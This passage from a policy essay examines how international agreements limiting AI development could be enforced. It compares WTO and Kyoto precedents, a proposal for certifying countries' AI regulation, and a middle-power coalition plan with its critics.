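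The WTO has also struggled to keep a great power inside its system. Although WTO penalties are modest, the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases. A country that loses a case can now usually prevent a final ruling, and any authorised retaliation, by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

### Getting the terms into a treaty

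Governments would have to accept these terms before any breach, and those that expected to face the penalties would have reason to refuse. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* describes how this happened with the Kyoto Protocol, where the countries most sceptical of enforcement were those that doubted they would comply. The United States, Canada and the EU supported enforcement, apparently because they assumed it would apply to others. The United States then refused to accept its own emissions target, and Canada later withdrew.

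The article distinguishes penalties for members that break the rules from penalties for countries that refuse to join. Penalties for members seem more legitimate because those countries chose to take part, but members usually have to adopt them by consensus. Members can penalize outsiders without the outsiders' consent. The article recommends that a willing group adopt strong enforcement first and bring in reluctant countries later, because those countries would block it if they joined at the beginning.

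For AI limits, this would mean writing the penalties before the least willing great power joined. The MIRI draft instead starts with both the United States and China, so either one could weaken the penalties.

Voters may be less of an obstacle than governments. The article cites a 2013 study in which Tingley and Tomz found little public support for emitting more in response to another country's emissions, but significant support for linking climate cooperation to other issues such as trade. If people felt the same way about AI, a government could defend tariffs on a state that broke the limits more easily than it could defend restarting dangerous development.

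### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether each country's regulation of AI met common standards. It would assess countries, not companies or individual models. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

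The proposal borrows from existing bodies for aviation, shipping and finance. For example, the Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere are then more cautious about doing business there. National regulators would deal directly with AI companies, which should ease fears that foreign inspectors would steal company secrets.

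A country could lose its own certificate if it failed to enforce the restrictions. If the organization withdrew China's certificate and Germany went on importing Chinese AI services, Germany would risk losing access to the Japanese, French and other certified markets. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual collective action problem, because countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

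That would stop a single punisher from staying out while the others bear the burden. It does much less to prevent renegotiation, because Farrell and Maskin expect the punishers to act together to avoid a punishment. Germany, Japan and France might each be afraid to stay out alone, yet all three could vote to restore China's certificate. The rule makes the threat subgame-perfect, but the threat is renegotiation-proof only if the body that issues certificates is independent enough to refuse a pardon the punishers want.

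The Financial Action Task Force is not an encouraging precedent for dealing with major powers. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but it did not add Russia to its blacklist at its following meetings, despite Ukraine's requests.

The import ban would also be hard to enforce. An inspector can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but nobody can tell by looking at a car whether a foreign AI model helped write its software. A ban on AI services themselves would be easier to enforce and would affect far less trade.

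Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, excluding systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. This was reasonable in 2023 because private companies did most frontier development and military agreements would take longer. But the exclusion would weaken a training cap, because a government could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry.

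Countries would also need compatible laws before anyone could certify them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that only a handful of the jurisdictions it covers prohibit AI systems based on what they can do. Existing law more often provides a basis for banning particular kinds of conduct. Some countries, including France, Germany and Singapore, rely on absolute bans, while others allow an activity under certain conditions. An agreement written in one style would not fit easily into a legal system that used the other.

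Adding certification need not take long. The same study reports that the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, introduced a certification framework in 2026 to support AI prohibitions dating from 2023.

### A coalition of middle powers

Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could begin and others could join later. Conjecture, a British AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI have developed a much more confrontational version of this idea. Under their plan, middle powers (countries with some economic weight but no realistic chance of winning a race to superintelligence) would form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. The coalition would then press both to accept inspections like those Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI.

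The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU and India together would just about meet both conditions. Until then, no member would have to anger a superpower or bear the cost of sanctions, so signing early would be fairly safe.

Under the plan, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would move in fixed steps to stricter export controls, targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. All members would take each step at the same time to spread the target's retaliation across the whole coalition. Members would also claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

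Under the plan, membership is meant to become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last one outside would face isolation from the rest of the world. This is plausible for a coalition that already includes most of the world economy. If the coalition had only 20% of the world economy, the target could still trade with the other 80%, and an embargo might hurt the members more than the target.

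One critic objected that the United States could pressure members separately and make leaving early attractive. If American retaliation cost each of 20 members 0.5% of GDP, the United States could offer one of them an exemption and a promise of military protection. That member might think its departure would hardly weaken the other 19. The United States could then make the same offer to each of them. Members that act together spread the first round of retaliation among themselves, but the United States can still treat them differently afterwards.

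The drafters conceded that their first version did not address this. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave, but said the coalition would ultimately depend on leaders who were deeply convinced of the danger. They thought it would be hard to tempt a government to leave if it believed that, even if superintelligence went well, its country would effectively disappear under American control.

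Conviction of that kind would certainly help. Heavy penalties for leaving the coalition are less convincing, because the remaining members would have to start a trade war with a former partner while they were already in one with the United States. They would probably be tempted to leave the departure unpunished. Deposits would suit this coalition better, since a departing member would lose its money without anyone having to impose new sanctions. The forfeited money could also compensate the members that the United States had hurt most.

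Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take for these countries to change AI development abroad. But he thinks it is impossible to sell, because it requires politically very different countries to commit everything, gives them no way to back down, and greatly rewards any member that defects. He argues that their governments are already short of money and influence and would resent advice to sacrifice national interests for a global mission. He thinks the US government would also take offense and the AI safety movement would lose credibility.

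Leicht would rather see middle powers prepare for AI's effects at home, for example by investing in defences against its misuse. He accepts that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it would be economically suicidal. They might use it anyway if AI damaged their economies badly enough.

His point about the rewards for leaving is the most damaging, since the drafters have only a partial answer to it. The lack of a way back is less clearly a flaw, because a coalition that could not easily retreat would make a more credible threat, though fewer governments would agree to join it. The drafters admit that timing is critical. They expect that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was close and would bring it total victory.
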